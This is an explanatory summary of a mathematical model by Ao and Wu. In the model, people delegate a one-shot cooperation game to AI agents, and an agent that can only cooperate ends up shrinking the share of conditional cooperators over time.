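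Some players are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in satisfaction, not money, when both sides cooperate. They cooperate if they think the other player probably will. Players cannot see each other's type. With these payoffs, if conditional cooperators make up less than half of the population, they will not risk cooperating, so everyone defects and gets 1.

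Now each player chooses an AI agent to act for her. An ordinary agent can cooperate or defect, while a "moral AI" can only cooperate. "Moral" refers only to this restriction, so the agent doesn't have to have values of its own. Both kinds are free, and each player sees the other's choice of agent before the game begins. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with the moral AI knows her partner will cooperate, so she cooperates too. Selfish players never choose the moral AI, because they would lose the option to defect.

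If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, the model's formulas give these results.

| | Share of the population | Average payoff, not counting satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 20% | 1.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with an ordinary agent | 13% | 1.4 |
| Selfish players | 67% | 1.8 |

The moral AI produces cooperation where there was none. Conditional cooperators average a payoff of 2, counting their satisfaction, which is twice what they would get without AI, so they have good reason to use it. But selfish players do best materially, because they can exploit everyone who has the moral AI. Ao and Wu assume that preferences with higher material payoffs become more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from a third towards a sixth, at which point nobody chooses the moral AI any more. Without it, everyone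 would have kept defecting for equal payoffs, and the share would have stayed at a third.

The population changes because people with one set of motives do better than people with another. This differs from moral deskilling, because no individual's judgment or motives get worse. It also differs from the familiar worry that firms with scruples lose to firms without them. In the model, the restriction makes the moral AI worth choosing, and the AI's success gradually reduces demand for it.

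Some changes to the assumptions have surprising effects. If players can't always see which agent the other has chosen, the decline stops sooner, because a promise that others may not see attracts less cooperation, so fewer people make it. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, the decline goes slightly further, because a restriction with a small loophole stays attractive to users for longer.

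The most important change is to let players refuse to deal with each other. Everyone, including selfish players, may then choose the moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't. In that outcome, selfish players and conditional cooperators earn the same, so conditional cooperators stop dwindling. But Ao and Wu also find possible outcomes in which selfish players still do better, so a right to refuse does not guarantee the good result.

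The paper is purely mathematical and contains no evidence about real people. Its players never meet twice, have no reputations, and do not learn to value honesty from their parents or friends. Its main result is least plausible in markets where people can choose their partners. If Ana used an agent that could not break a promise, she could stop buying from a supplier who took advantage of it and tell other buyers why. The result is more plausible for a family applying to the only benefits agency in the country, because the family can't take its claim elsewhere.
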